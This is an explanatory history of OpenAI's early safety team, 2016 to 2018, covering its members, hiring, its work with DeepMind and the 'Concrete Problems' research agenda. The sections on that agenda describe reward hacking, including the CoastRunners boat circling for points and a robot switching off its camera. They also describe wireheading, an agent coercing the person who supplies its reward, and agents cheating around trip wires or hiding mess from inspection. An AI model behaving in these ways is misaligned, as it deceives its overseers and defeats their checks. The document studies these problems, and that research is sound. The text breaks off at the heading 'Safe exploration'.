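# OpenAI's early safety team and its research, 2016 to 2018

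## What AI safety research looked like in 2016

Between 2016 and 2018, OpenAI's small early safety team studied how to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems do what people want. Dario Amodei, a physicist who had moved into machine learning, led the group, and Paul Christiano joined him. They ran experiments on the learning systems of the time, whereas much of the earlier writing on the subject had been philosophy or mathematics. With colleagues at the AI company DeepMind, they worked on a method, later called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people teach a system its goal by judging its behaviour.

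These researchers used "AI safety" to mean research on preventing AI systems from causing harm that their makers did not intend. Alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with getting a system to pursue what its designers or users actually want. The worry extended beyond existing products to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Many writers spoke of "superintelligence" instead. Amodei told Robert Wiblin in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (2017), an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that he preferred "AGI" because nobody knows whether machines will far exceed the human level.

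### How a program learns to play a video game

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) described a DeepMind program that learned to play seven games for the Atari 2600, a 1980s console, from the picture on the screen. The program illustrates all of the handful of technical ideas that most of what follows depends on.

The core of the program was a neural network, a mathematical function that turns an input into an output using a great many adjustable numbers called weights. Training a network means adjusting the weights repeatedly until the output comes close to some target. The input was the last four screen images, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels. The output was one number for each move the game allowed, which ranged from 4 to 18 moves depending on the game. The programmers did not supply descriptions of objects in the games, such as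 balls, paddles or aliens.

The training method was reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Reward is a number that arrives after each action, and the rule that produces it is the reward function. For the Atari player the reward was the change in the game score. (During training the researchers counted every gain as 1 and every loss as −1, so that the same settings would suit games with very different scoring.) Since a move may pay off only much later, the program has to care about future points too, though somewhat less than about immediate ones. The quantity it tries to maximise from step *t* onwards is

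$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where each *r* is the reward at one step and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1.

Each output of the network is an estimate of this sum for one possible move. After the program makes the move, it can compute a better estimate by adding the reward it received to γ times the network's highest estimate for the next screen. Training adjusts the weights to shrink the gap between the two estimates. Over millions of screens, the network learns first which moves score points, and then which earlier moves set them up.

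The remaining term is the policy, the part of an RL system that chooses an action given what it observes. The Atari player's policy was to take the move with the highest estimate, except that it made some moves at random to try new things. All moves were random at the start, and the random share fell to one in ten over the first million frames. In many other systems, a neural network is itself the policy and outputs the action directly. Practitioners often use "policy" to mean the whole agent. OpenAI's *Part 1*, a tutorial on the key concepts of RL, attributes this habit to the policy being in effect the agent's brain.

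The player beat all earlier methods on six of the seven games and a human expert on three, using the same design and settings for every game. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, a network trained on one game could not play another well, and games such as *Montezuma's Revenge*, which go for long stretches without giving any points, were a problem. Such games were hard because the program could learn about good play only from the score. By 2020 a more elaborate system had succeeded at 57 games.

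### Why a goal is hard to write down

In most Atari games the score is close enough to what a human player wants, but in the boat-racing game *CoastRunners* it is not. Players understand the aim as finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the others, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for completing the course. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Amodei described an RL agent that found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each pass so that the targets had just reappeared. The agent repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, yet it scored on average 20 percent more than human players without having to finish the race.

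Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent scores highly on its reward function in a way the designer did not intend. The boat example is useful for two reasons, although the boat harmed no one and a single game is weak evidence about what more capable systems will do. First, OpenAI's researchers had put the game into an internal benchmark on the assumption that its score reflected performance in the race, so people who studied such failures professionally had missed this one. Second, the agent had learned its task well, and a stronger learner with the same reward function would presumably have circled the lagoon more efficiently.

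Someone could probably fix the boat race by writing a better rule, but Amodei told Wiblin that games are the easy case. A short script can check who has won at chess or Go, however intricate the play. It can't check whether a program has carried on a conversation well, or has been a useful personal assistant without passing its user's private information to the user's boss. Spelling out such a goal in full would take a programmer a very long time and probably lead to a mistake, while a short rule would leave out most of what matters.

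When a system acts outside a game, it can also do damage because of what its reward function leaves out. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the hypothetical example of a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because the reward function gives no value to the vase. The designer can add a penalty for breaking vases, but the room also has walls and electrical sockets, and nobody can list everything a robot should leave alone.

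Amodei thought the field was misdirecting its effort, according to *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), a blogger's summary of a talk with him. He reasoned that an intelligent system has to predict its surroundings, act on the predictions, and have goals, which may be complex. Researchers had concentrated on prediction and action, which made sense while there were still plenty of problems to work on where the goal was as simple as winning at Go. If they continued this way, people might reach AGI with little practice in specifying complicated goals, and the sooner AGI came, the less practice they would have.

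### The field around 2016

Until shortly before 2016, very few people had worked on AI safety. *Superintelligence* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, did more than any other book to change the public discussion. It is about the danger from machines far more capable than people. In *The AI Safety Landscape* (2016), the blogger and occasional donor Peter wrote that he thought the book had changed few minds among those already interested but had made many more people willing to voice concern. He thought this was because it looked academic and neutral enough to cite, while similar arguments from outside universities had lacked prestige.

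New funding and institutions followed in 2015 and 2016. The *Timeline of AI safety* lists a January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, held by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, that one participant in the field later called the turning point for top academics. Elon Musk gave $10 million for research grants the same year. In August 2016 the computer scientist Stuart Russell opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley with $5.6 million from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

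The oldest organisation in the field was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit founded under another name in 2000. Its main programme, agent foundations, was mathematical research on what goal-directed reasoning is and how an ideal agent could be made reliable. Soares and Fallenstein explained in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014) that, since little was known about how smarter-than-human systems would be designed, they wanted to develop the basic concepts and theory most likely to be useful whatever the design. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) lists topics including reasoning under logical uncertainty (how to weigh a mathematical statement that has not yet been proved or refuted) and reliable reasoning for agents that improve themselves. Such work does not require training a neural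 network. The division from mainstream research was narrowing, however. In July 2016 MIRI announced a second, concurrent agenda on value alignment, and Peter observed that its work had moved somewhat towards the kind of AI that machine learning researchers expected to see.

The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed at Oxford, had around 24 people including support staff. It leaned towards AI strategy, which covered who might develop advanced AI, under what competitive pressures, and how openly. Its *Annual Review 2016* names this as an area of comparative advantage, but the institute also did technical work and met DeepMind researchers every week. One joint paper with DeepMind, *Safely Interruptible Agents*, explored how people could repeatedly interrupt certain reinforcement learning agents without the agents learning from the interruptions.

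Most machine learning researchers belonged to none of these circles. Amodei told Wiblin his impression was that they largely took AI safety to mean a fear that machines would turn malevolent and attack their creators. He thought those who knew better worried that talk of safety would feed that fear. He had no survey to support this, but the public disputes of the time partly fit it. In September 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni published an article in *MIT Technology Review* that used his own poll of AI researchers to deny that experts saw superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in November that Bostrom's case rested on the reasons why a superintelligent system might do great harm and on the value of starting early, not on such systems being imminent.

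The theorists and the experimenters agreed, at least, that malevolence was not the problem. MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome* suggests replacing the usual picture of the Terminator with Mickey Mouse in *Fantasia*, who enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and then cannot make it stop. The broom bears Mickey no ill will, but like the boat in the lagoon, it follows an instruction that falls short of what its author meant.

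### OpenAI and DeepMind

OpenAI (2015) announced itself on 11 December 2015 as a nonprofit research company. Its co-chairs were Musk and Sam Altman, its research director was the machine learning researcher Ilya Sutskever, and its chief technology officer was Greg Brockman, formerly of the payments company Stripe. Backers had committed $1 billion, of which OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years. The founders wrote that AI might eventually reach human performance on virtually every intellectual task, and that it could then do society great good or great damage. They added that a leading laboratory with no duty to make money could put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest.

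Safety had a small place in the announcement. In the copy that Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, posted for the Future of Life Institute on the same day, AI should be spread as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely", but the version now on OpenAI's website has only "as possible". An undated early page from OpenAI describes the mission more directly, as building safe AGI and distributing its benefits widely. Amodei, who arrived in mid-2016 and had no part in choosing the name OpenAI, told Wiblin that some people had once taken it to mean giving everyone a copy of an AGI with no precautions. He understood it to refer to the benefits.

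OpenAI's nearest counterpart was DeepMind, by then part of Google. Amodei said the two labs had a similar outlook. By his account, both had safety teams and focused on reinforcement learning across many environments, while other institutions put more into learning from labelled examples. OpenAI was smaller and hired more slowly.

### The positions in dispute

Amodei held that safety could be ordinary machine learning research. He argued that a badly specified goal can cause the same kind of failure in a game-playing program, a cleaning robot or an AGI, so researchers should study the problem in systems they can experiment on and extend the solutions as systems improve.

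Christiano considered the possibility that AGI would be built with roughly the techniques already known, without any new insight into intelligence. Nobody knew how to align such a system, and he proposed working directly on that problem, which he called prosaic alignment.

People at MIRI suspected that this sort of work missed the hard part, which concerns systems smarter than the people judging them. Amodei accepted that an AGI could in principle destroy humanity, but not that this was the likely outcome or that avoiding it required solving some extremely hard mathematical problem.

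Other critics say the harm comes from how people build and use AI systems: whose data they use, who deploys the systems and on whom. In their view, a better algorithm can leave the main problem unsolved. In *Concrete Problems*, Amodei and colleagues supported work on fairness, privacy, security and policy, but treated it as separate from the accidents they wanted to study.

Another objection is that safety research inside a laboratory trying to build AGI adds to the danger, because a system that follows its users' wishes more closely is a more useful product and a reason to build the next one. OpenAI generally held that working on AI safety required being at the forefront of AI. Amodei told Wiblin that his own work might speed up progress "a little bit", and that he expected the effect to be minor.

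## The members, size and place of the safety team at OpenAI

In its first year, OpenAI's safety team had at most two permanent members, Amodei and Christiano. Most of the evidence about its size comes from interviews in which members were also trying to recruit people. They had no obvious reason to misstate the team's size, but their accounts of how colleagues saw the team deserve more caution.

### Amodei and Christiano

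Amodei earned a doctorate in physics at Princeton, specialising in models and measurements of the brain, and did no machine learning until he was 28 or 29. He then helped lead work on Deep Speech 2, a speech recognition system, at the Chinese company Baidu, before moving to Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups. He told Wiblin that he joined OpenAI around July 2016, and OpenAI announced his arrival in August. He joined because it had talented researchers and he could think about safety there alongside ongoing AI research.

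*Concrete Problems*, the paper that set the team's programme, had come out in June, shortly before the team formed. Three of its six authors, Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané, worked at Google. Jacob Steinhardt was at Stanford, John Schulman was at OpenAI, and Christiano was a doctoral student at Berkeley.

Christiano seems to have reached OpenAI a little before Amodei, though not as a permanent employee. In an undated *Team update*, Brockman welcomed him as a student who had written extensively about AI safety and had won two paper awards at STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. Brockman also welcomed Jie Tang, who co-wrote the August announcement about Amodei, in the same notice. OpenAI's *Team update* of January 2017 lists Christiano among seven former interns who had joined full-time. OpenAI then had 45 staff, so he and Amodei made up about 4 percent. Christiano finished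 his doctorate in 2017, according to Filan's (2021) introduction to a podcast interview with him.

### Two people, or three or four

By July 2017 OpenAI's staff had grown to about 55. Amodei told Wiblin that the safety team was so far "myself and Paul Christiano", with a third person due in a few weeks. Later in the conversation he put the number at three or four.

The team had two members. Amodei estimated that three or four people at OpenAI were actively doing technical safety work, after Wiblin had guessed 5 percent of the staff. Tom Brown probably accounts for part of the difference. Brown, a former start-up founder, had joined OpenAI by January 2017 and co-wrote *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), the paper on RLHF. Amodei named him as a co-author but not as a member of the team. The expected recruit may account for the rest.

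On a staff of 55, a safety team of two would be 3.6 percent, a team of three 5.5 percent and a team of four 7.3 percent. Counting everyone who contributed to the research would give a higher figure, since OpenAI took interns from Russell's centre at Berkeley and three of the preferences paper's six authors worked at DeepMind. The safety team's share of working hours might well be lower, because Amodei spent part of his time on research that was only loosely about safety, to keep up with where AI was going. The team also gave some thought to how AI organisations could cooperate with one another and with policymakers.

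### Later arrivals

Amodei did not name the third member. It may have been Geoffrey Irving, who was on the team within about a year, though in the same interview Amodei mentioned him only as a friend who worked on proving theorems with neural networks. Irving had done that work at Google Brain, according to the Future of Life Institute. The date of his move to OpenAI is uncertain.

In Wiblin and Harris's *PhD or programming?* (2018), an interview published that November, Daniel Ziegler said he had been at OpenAI for about four months, so he started around the middle of the year. He was the team's first research engineer, hired to turn the researchers' ideas into working code and run the experiments. This gave Christiano and Irving more time to think about the ideas, so Irving must have joined by then. Ziegler also mentioned Josh Achiam as a researcher on the team.

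He put the team at "like six people", with a couple more about to join. Amodei, Christiano, Irving, Achiam and Ziegler make five, so at least one person is unidentified. Six people would have been 11 percent of OpenAI's staff in July 2017, but OpenAI had kept hiring since then, so the share was presumably lower.

| Person | Role | Dates | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Team leader | From about July 2016 | Wiblin |
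| Paul Christiano | Researcher | Intern in 2016, full-time by January 2017 | OpenAI |
| Tom Brown | Co-author, not counted as a member | At OpenAI by January 2017 | OpenAI |
| Third member, unnamed | Not stated | Due within weeks of July 2017 | Wiblin |
| Geoffrey Irving | Researcher | On the team by mid-2018, start uncertain | Wiblin and Harris |
| Daniel Ziegler | Research engineer | From about mid-2018 | Wiblin and Harris |
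| Josh Achiam | Researcher | On the team by November 2018, start uncertain | Wiblin and Harris |
| Chris Olah | Researcher on interpreting neural networks | Had announced a move to OpenAI by November 2018 | Wiblin and Harris |

### From one team to four

Amodei moved on to directing research across OpenAI, apparently in 2018, and it is unclear who then ran the safety team as a whole. Catherine Olsson, a former OpenAI engineer whom Wiblin and Harris interviewed together with Ziegler, still called it "Dario's team" in November 2018.

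By the following spring there was no longer a single small team to run. Irving (2019), in *Safety at OpenAI*, a set of slides from April of that year, divided the organisation into capability, safety and policy, and divided safety into four groups:

- Reflection worked on learning what people want by asking them questions.
- Clarity tried to interpret what goes on inside neural networks.
- Robustness studied what can go wrong even when a system has the right objective.
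- Foresight studied how neural networks change as they get larger.

Irving led the Reflection group, according to *Why I joined AISI*, his essay about later moving to the British government's AI Safety Institute. Christiano was probably in the same group. In Wiblin and Harris's *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message* (2019), he described working on a sub-team that covered debate and amplification, two methods for supervising systems whose work people cannot fully check. He later ran OpenAI's language model alignment team, according to Filan.

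The reorganisation makes later headcounts hard to compare with the early ones. In 2017 the safety team handled relations with other laboratories and governments as a sideline, but by 2019 a separate policy division handled them. Safety had also taken in Foresight, a team made up mostly of former physicists. One member, Danny Hernandez, worked on measuring AI progress and what drives it. Koehler, Wiblin and Harris (2020), in *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress*, called Foresight one of OpenAI's safety teams, but Foresight's measurements were meant to inform anyone making decisions about AI, including people in industry.

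### Whom the team hired

Amodei told Wiblin that OpenAI did not lower its machine learning standard for people who wanted to work on safety. He looked for great technical strength and a real interest in where AI was heading. He thought only the technical strength was scarce, since plenty of people cared about the problem. In his experience, people who understood machine learning better also tended to grasp the safety issues better once they thought about them.

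A doctorate helped, but OpenAI didn't require one. Amodei's co-author Olah had never been to college, though Amodei said that someone without the usual credentials had to prove even more. Amodei advised anyone unsure of their ability to take a model from a recent paper, build it and get it working quickly, which resembled the test OpenAI gave applicants. He warned that safety researchers would have to set much of their own direction because the field had so little literature.

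Ziegler entered a doctoral programme at Stanford with almost no background in machine learning and went on leave after two weeks. Some months later he spent about six weeks preparing for OpenAI's interview. He worked through Achiam's list of about fifty important papers on deep reinforcement learning, reading one or two a day and rebuilding a handful of the systems they described. OpenAI and MIRI both offered him jobs, and he chose OpenAI because its team's approach looked the most promising to him.

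The team's hiring requirements loosened as its work changed. Ziegler told Wiblin and Harris that by November 2018 the team was advertising for a general software engineer who need not know any machine learning, for jobs such as building a website to collect people's judgements. Irving reported in his April 2019 slides that OpenAI was trying to hire social scientists. Debate and amplification both depend on how well people reason and judge, so testing them required experiments on people, and machine learning researchers had little training in that. Irving recalled in a 2026 interview with Tom Reed that he also brought in Beth Barnes, who ran trials of debate between people.

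A high technical bar made it harder for the team of two to grow, but it also meant that its members could expect their colleagues to take them seriously as researchers.

### How colleagues saw the work

Amodei told Wiblin that most people at OpenAI thought safety was worth considering, but that many doubted anyone could usefully work on it yet. He had been trying to change their minds with *Concrete Problems* and the preferences paper. Some colleagues said they now saw how to do safety research. Others thought the work looked like ordinary machine learning and could not tell what it had to do with AGI.

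Amodei responded to the doubters by writing another paper to spell out the connection. He also admitted that they might be right, because the systems people eventually build could be different enough that the team's research would have no bearing on their safety. He accepted that risk because he would still have done some worthwhile machine learning, and if the doubters were wrong, an early start would be very valuable.

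Ziegler gave a more positive account in 2018. He said people throughout the company respected the safety team, and that it probably helped that the team did "legitimate-seeming" machine learning research. His account fits the hiring policy, but it is weak evidence that the doubts had gone away, because he had been at OpenAI for four months and was a member of the team.

The team was still a small part of a laboratory devoted mainly to making AI more capable. OpenAI's biggest efforts were large engineering projects in robotics and in *Dota 2*, a video game played by teams of five. By Ziegler's account, a typical safety project had one researcher or one and a half. The largest in late 2018 had about four people, who were trying to extend learning from human feedback to systems that use ordinary language.

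Some work outside the team, such as Universe, was related to safety. Universe was a software platform meant to let learning systems play any of thousands of browser games, including the boat race *CoastRunners*. Amodei, who worked on the machine learning side, was excited about using it to study safety because he could train an agent on one racing game, move it to another and see how it misbehaved. But the connection to the games turned out to work badly with the learning algorithms. Olsson, who also worked on Universe, added that the games ran only in real time, while much progress in reinforcement learning came from running environments faster than real time. OpenAI had scaled the project back by mid-2017.

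Ian Goodfellow studied adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered in slight ways so that a neural network misclassifies them. Amodei saw this as related to distributional shift, in which a system encounters situations unlike those in its training. Amodei called Goodfellow a colleague in July 2017, but by November 2018 Goodfellow had a team at Google Brain that included Olsson.

Olsson thought the label "AI safety" was a poor guide to who was doing relevant work. She told Wiblin and Harris that very little research at Google Brain was called AI safety, yet people there were studying how to inspect neural networks, make them robust and keep them from treating people unfairly. By the same reasoning, a headcount of OpenAI's safety team leaves out some of the people whose research was relevant to safety.

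### The arrangement with DeepMind

Because the team was so small, it did much of its early work with DeepMind. The preferences paper had three authors from each laboratory: Christiano, Brown and Amodei from OpenAI, and Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg from DeepMind.

Amodei told Wiblin that part of the motive was to get the two organisations to work together. He had known some of DeepMind's founders for a while, and he thought friendships between people at different laboratories made conflict less likely, because people who know each other can settle a disagreement before fear takes over. He encouraged job applicants to consider DeepMind's safety team as well as his own. He did not know whether the same approach could work with many more organisations, but he hoped so and said it would not be easy.

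In his summary of the interview, Wiblin described the two laboratories as cooperating closely to share safety research and to prevent a race to deploy technology before anyone had shown it to be safe. In Wiblin and Harris's *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (2018), however, Leike said that the collaboration on technical safety had only just started and that some follow-up work was in progress. He wished the laboratories would work together more closely. Friends at the two laboratories had written papers together, but neither Amodei nor Leike claimed that the laboratories had agreed not to race.

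According to Wiblin and Harris, Christiano said in 2019 that he felt the gap between his group's thinking and that of the people working on long-term safety at DeepMind had narrowed over the past year.

### How outsiders judged the output

Few outsiders tried to assess the field as a whole. One donor with experience in finance did so under a pseudonym, reading a large share of the year's papers to advise other donors. The donor's review for 2017 had no separate entry for OpenAI, but in it the donor called the preferences paper possibly the best of the year and said the system performed much better than expected. The donor also counted about 95 papers that took up problems from *Concrete Problems*, which is a sign of its influence more than its quality. The donor was wary of giving much credit to research that made present systems safer without addressing the larger problems, since it might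 simply speed up AI.

OpenAI had its own entry in the 2018 review, and the reviewer rated the papers on amplification and debate as excellent. The reviewer's one complaint about the amplification paper was that all its examples used algorithms in place of people.

The reviewer was giving a personal opinion of published papers, not judging whether the methods would work on more advanced systems. The reviewer had once been a summer fellow at MIRI and still had friends there, so the praise did not come from someone already committed to OpenAI's approach. The reviewer thought individual donations would make little difference to a team inside such a well-funded organisation, and suggested that readers apply for a job there instead.

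## The position that safety can be studied as problems in present-day machine learning

Amodei had known for some time about the warnings of Bostrom and of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI. In *Transcript* (Conn, 2016), a podcast interview for the Future of Life Institute, he said he found them thought-provoking, but as a machine learning researcher he wanted to stick for now to the kinds of systems people had already built. Writers on AI safety usually described AGI as having a utility function (a rule that scores every possible outcome) and various incentives. Amodei told Wiblin that these descriptions were not actionable and seemed to rest on many assumptions nobody was discussing.

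Amodei's own worry came from speech recognition. A system trained on 10,000 hours of American speech may transcribe an American perfectly but do terribly with a British or Indian speaker, without warning the user that it is failing. Engineers could fix such faults one at a time, but Amodei wanted general principles that would give at least a statistical guarantee of how a system would behave, and very few people seemed to be looking for them.

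### Amodei's case for experiments

He first argued that a mistake in a system's goal causes the same kind of failure whether the system plays a video game or is an AGI. Nobody had built an AGI to experiment on, but he said researchers who want to study something abstract or far off normally look for a similar problem they can test now. He therefore wanted problems with both a short-term and a long-term version. For example, a photo app may mislabel people who look different from those in its training pictures. An AGI trained in a simulation may break things when it starts acting in the real world, for much the same reason. Researchers could start with the photo app and update their methods as systems became more powerful. The reinforcement learning framework already had this breadth, since it covers both walking across a grid and playing Go.

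Amodei also put great weight on feedback. A researcher can guess that a system has some fault, test that guess, find it half right and try again. He thought people could easily fool themselves with long chains of untested reasoning, so he was suspicious of purely mathematical work on safety, although he did not rule it out. He expected formal methods to be more productive once researchers understood how they fitted in with current systems.

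According to *Conversation with Dario Amodei*, Amodei wanted safety research to be worth doing as ordinary machine learning even if long-term safety did not matter. The blogger who wrote the summary asked why industry would not then do this research anyway. Amodei answered that it has short-run benefits but larger long-run ones, so companies will tend to underinvest in it. The field also had more promising directions than researchers, and researchers' interests heavily influenced which ones they explored.

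The argument holds only if the failures of weak and powerful systems are alike in the ways that matter for fixing them, and Amodei did not claim to know that they were. They would be more alike if developers built AGI with roughly the techniques already known, which is the case that Christiano's prosaic alignment addresses. Amodei thought powerful systems would almost certainly have some problems of their own, and he was much less confident that anyone could identify those problems early. He accepted that his team's work might turn out to have no bearing on the final systems, but thought the team would still have done worthwhile machine learning. That consolation depends on the assumption that faster progress in machine learning does no harm.

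### The agenda of June 2016

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned this position into a list of research projects. It set the agenda for OpenAI's safety team, but the team did not produce it. Amodei was still at Google, and Schulman was the only author to list OpenAI as his affiliation. Christiano listed Berkeley, though Amodei and colleagues noted in the acknowledgements that he had done a minority of his work at OpenAI and as a contractor elsewhere. In OpenAI's short announcement, *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), Christiano and Brockman credited the Google Brain researchers with leading the paper.

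"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is about accidents, which Amodei and colleagues defined as unintended harmful behaviour that can result from poor design of an AI system. The designer has a goal in mind, perhaps only loosely stated, and the system does something harmful that the designer did not expect. A hacker's attack on an AI system or a criminal's successful use of one is not an accident in this sense.

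Amodei and colleagues sorted accidents by the point at which the design goes wrong:

- The designer may choose the wrong objective, so that the system does harm even with unlimited data and perfect learning. Side effects and reward hacking belong here.
- The designer may be able to tell good behaviour from bad, but only by a check that costs too much to run often. The system then has to guess the rest, which creates the problem of scalable oversight.
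- The objective may be right while the learning goes wrong. A system can do damage while it is still trying things out (safe exploration), or it can meet conditions unlike its training (distributional shift).

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" argued that the problems it described were likely to matter more as systems gained autonomy and worked in more complicated surroundings. A speech recogniser only gives its output to a person, whereas a program that controls an industrial process can do harm that nobody is in a position to correct. The paper reviewed earlier research and proposed experiments but reported no new ones. It illustrated each problem with a fictional office-cleaning robot.

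### Side effects

The cleaning robot might knock over a vase to save time. Since nobody can list everything it should leave alone, Amodei and colleagues looked for a penalty on damage in general. An obvious candidate is to subtract some measure of how much the world has changed:

$$\text{reward} = \text{task reward} - \lambda \, d(s_t, s_0)$$

Here *s*₀ is the state of the office at the start, *s*ₜ is its state now, *d* measures the difference between them, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. But this rewards the robot for preventing any change. If someone moved a chair, the robot would score higher by putting it back.

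The designer could instead compare the office with how it would have looked at the same moment if the robot had done nothing. This excludes changes the robot did not cause, but doing nothing is hard to define. A robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may do more damage than one that keeps going. The result also depends on the choice of *d*, because a spinning fan can count as a constant feature of the room or as continual change, depending on the measure.

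Learning the penalty might avoid some of these difficulties. Painting robots and cleaning robots have different tasks, but both should avoid knocking over furniture, so a designer could train the side-effect part of the reward separately across many tasks and reuse it in a new one. Another suggestion was to make the robot uncertain about its reward function, on the assumption that a random change to a decent environment is more likely to be bad than good, which would give the robot a reason to avoid large effects.

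Amodei and colleagues also considered penalising an agent for getting into a position where it could easily do harm, such as carrying a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. An existing measure called empowerment comes close to measuring this. It is the largest possible mutual information between an agent's future actions and its future state, or roughly how much control the agent has over its future state, in bits. An agent in a locked room has more empowerment if it has the key.

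Empowerment measures how precisely an agent can control its environment, not how large its effects are. A button that cuts the power to a million homes counts as only one bit, because the agent can only press it or leave it alone. If a bystander writes down everything the agent does, the agent has maximum empowerment, even if the notes have little effect. A penalty on empowerment could even lead the agent to smash a vase, since that removes the option of breaking it later.

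"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggested an experiment in which an agent has to move a block through a space full of vases, and nothing in its reward refers to the vases. The layout would change every episode so that the agent could not memorise a safe path. If an agent with a general penalty for side effects learned to avoid the vases, researchers could test whether the same penalty worked in a new task and eventually in real surroundings.

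### Reward hacking and the boat race

A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess can collect the full reward by switching off its camera, and one rewarded for each mess it cleans can make more messes to clean. Amodei and colleagues argued that such failures have general causes, so telling each designer to be more careful is not enough.

One cause is that a robot can check whether the office is clean only through imperfect senses, so designers reward what it perceives. Another is Goodhart's law, an observation from economics that a measure stops being a good one when people target it. A robot's use of bleach may ordinarily track how much it cleans, but if the designer rewards the use of bleach, the robot may pour it down the drain. Feedback can also distort a measure. An advertising program that shows popular adverts in larger type makes them more popular still, until clicks no longer indicate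 which adverts are useful.

The reward also has to exist somewhere physical, such as in a sensor or a computer's memory, and an agent with enough freedom of action could tamper with it, which is called wireheading. Amodei and colleagues were particularly concerned about cases where a person supplies the reward, because the agent then has an incentive to coerce that person.

They listed ten partial remedies, several of which set one part of a system to check another:

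- The reward function could itself be a learning system that hunts for situations the agent rates highly and a person rates badly. The checker would have to be more powerful than the agent, at least in some sense.
- An agent that plans ahead could receive its reward for the future it predicts, before it acts. A plan to overwrite the reward function would then score badly under the present one.
- The designer could combine several rewards, for instance by taking the lowest. This fails if one bad behaviour raises all of them together.
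- The designer could leave a deliberate weakness as a trip wire and stop any agent that exploits it. A sufficiently capable agent might recognise the trap and cheat in a less obvious way.

Amodei and colleagues thought a full solution would be very difficult. They proposed an experiment with a "delusion box", an addition to a simulated world that lets an agent distort its own perceptions so that it appears to be doing well. Researchers would look for training methods that keep the agent working on the outside world even when the box is available.

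In the boat race of December 2016, Clark and Amodei's agent outscored human players by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly. Nobody had set up this example on purpose. Amodei told Wiblin that the targets also gave the boat bursts of speed, and that the researchers could not change the scoring because it was part of the game. He concluded that a small change in a reward function can change behaviour greatly, and that people cannot reliably predict the behaviour by reading the function.

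In *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), DeepMind researchers explained the boat's behaviour as a fault in reward shaping, which means giving an agent some reward along the way to make a task easier to learn. Such payments can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based". In a potential-based scheme the designer gives every state *s* a fixed value Φ(*s*), such as the boat's distance along the course, and for each move from *s* to *s′* pays

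$$\gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount factor. Over a long run these payments cancel, apart from a term that depends only on where the boat started, so circling earns nothing extra. The designer would still have to add a reward for finishing the race.

OpenAI suggested remedies that do not require a better formula. An agent could imitate human players, nearly all of whom try to finish the race. A person could judge some of the agent's runs, and a small amount of this feedback might have been enough to stop the circling. Or the agent could train on many racing games and infer what such games usually reward. Clark and Amodei warned that this last method could also fail. An agent trained on many games with a small penalty for leaving the road might learn that leaving the road matters little, even where the stakes are higher.

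By 2020, Krakovna and colleagues had collected about 60 examples of the same kind of failure. In one, researchers wanted an agent to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, so the agent flipped the red block upside down. Krakovna and colleagues argued that a better learning algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss, so specifying the task correctly becomes more important as algorithms improve. The list supports Amodei's claim that the problem is general, but it does not show how often the problem occurs, because it contains only cases that people noticed and reported, and many come from games and simulations.

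### Scalable oversight

A user who spent a few hours inspecting the office might be the best judge of the cleaning robot's work. No user will do that for every training run, so the designer relies on an easier check, such as whether dirt is visible. The same problem arises with lost property. The robot should throw away a sweet wrapper and keep a phone, but it would be useless if it asked about every object. Amodei gave Conn's listeners the example of a concert ticket, which is rubbish if the concert was yesterday and valuable if it is tomorrow.

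Amodei and colleagues proposed to study this as semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The agent sees its reward in only a small share of episodes, but the researchers score it on all of them. To do well, it has to find signs that are easier to observe and predict the reward, and learn when those signs are reliable. The robot might discover that the answer to "is the room clean?" predicts the result of a full inspection, and later that visible dirt predicts the answer. In the active version, the agent also chooses the episodes in which it sees the reward.

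They thought this arrangement might encourage openness. Sweeping dirt under a rug breaks the link between the user's immediate reaction and the real reward, so an agent that depends on that link has a reason not to do it. But this works only if the occasional full inspection includes looking under the rug.

Another approach is hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which a top agent gives a few broad instructions to agents below it and rewards them for following those instructions. Those agents delegate in turn, so people would need to supervise only the top agent. Amodei and colleagues noted that the lower agents might fail to serve the top agent's goals, just as the top agent might fail to serve a person's.

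The simplest experiment they suggested was a standard exercise, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart, in which the agent sees its reward in only a random 10 percent of episodes. This would test whether the agent learns nearly as fast as it would if it saw the reward in every episode. They suggested moving on to Atari games, and then to tasks in which a person supplies the rewards directly. Amodei later described the 2017 preferences paper as work on this problem and on reward hacking.

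### Safe exploration

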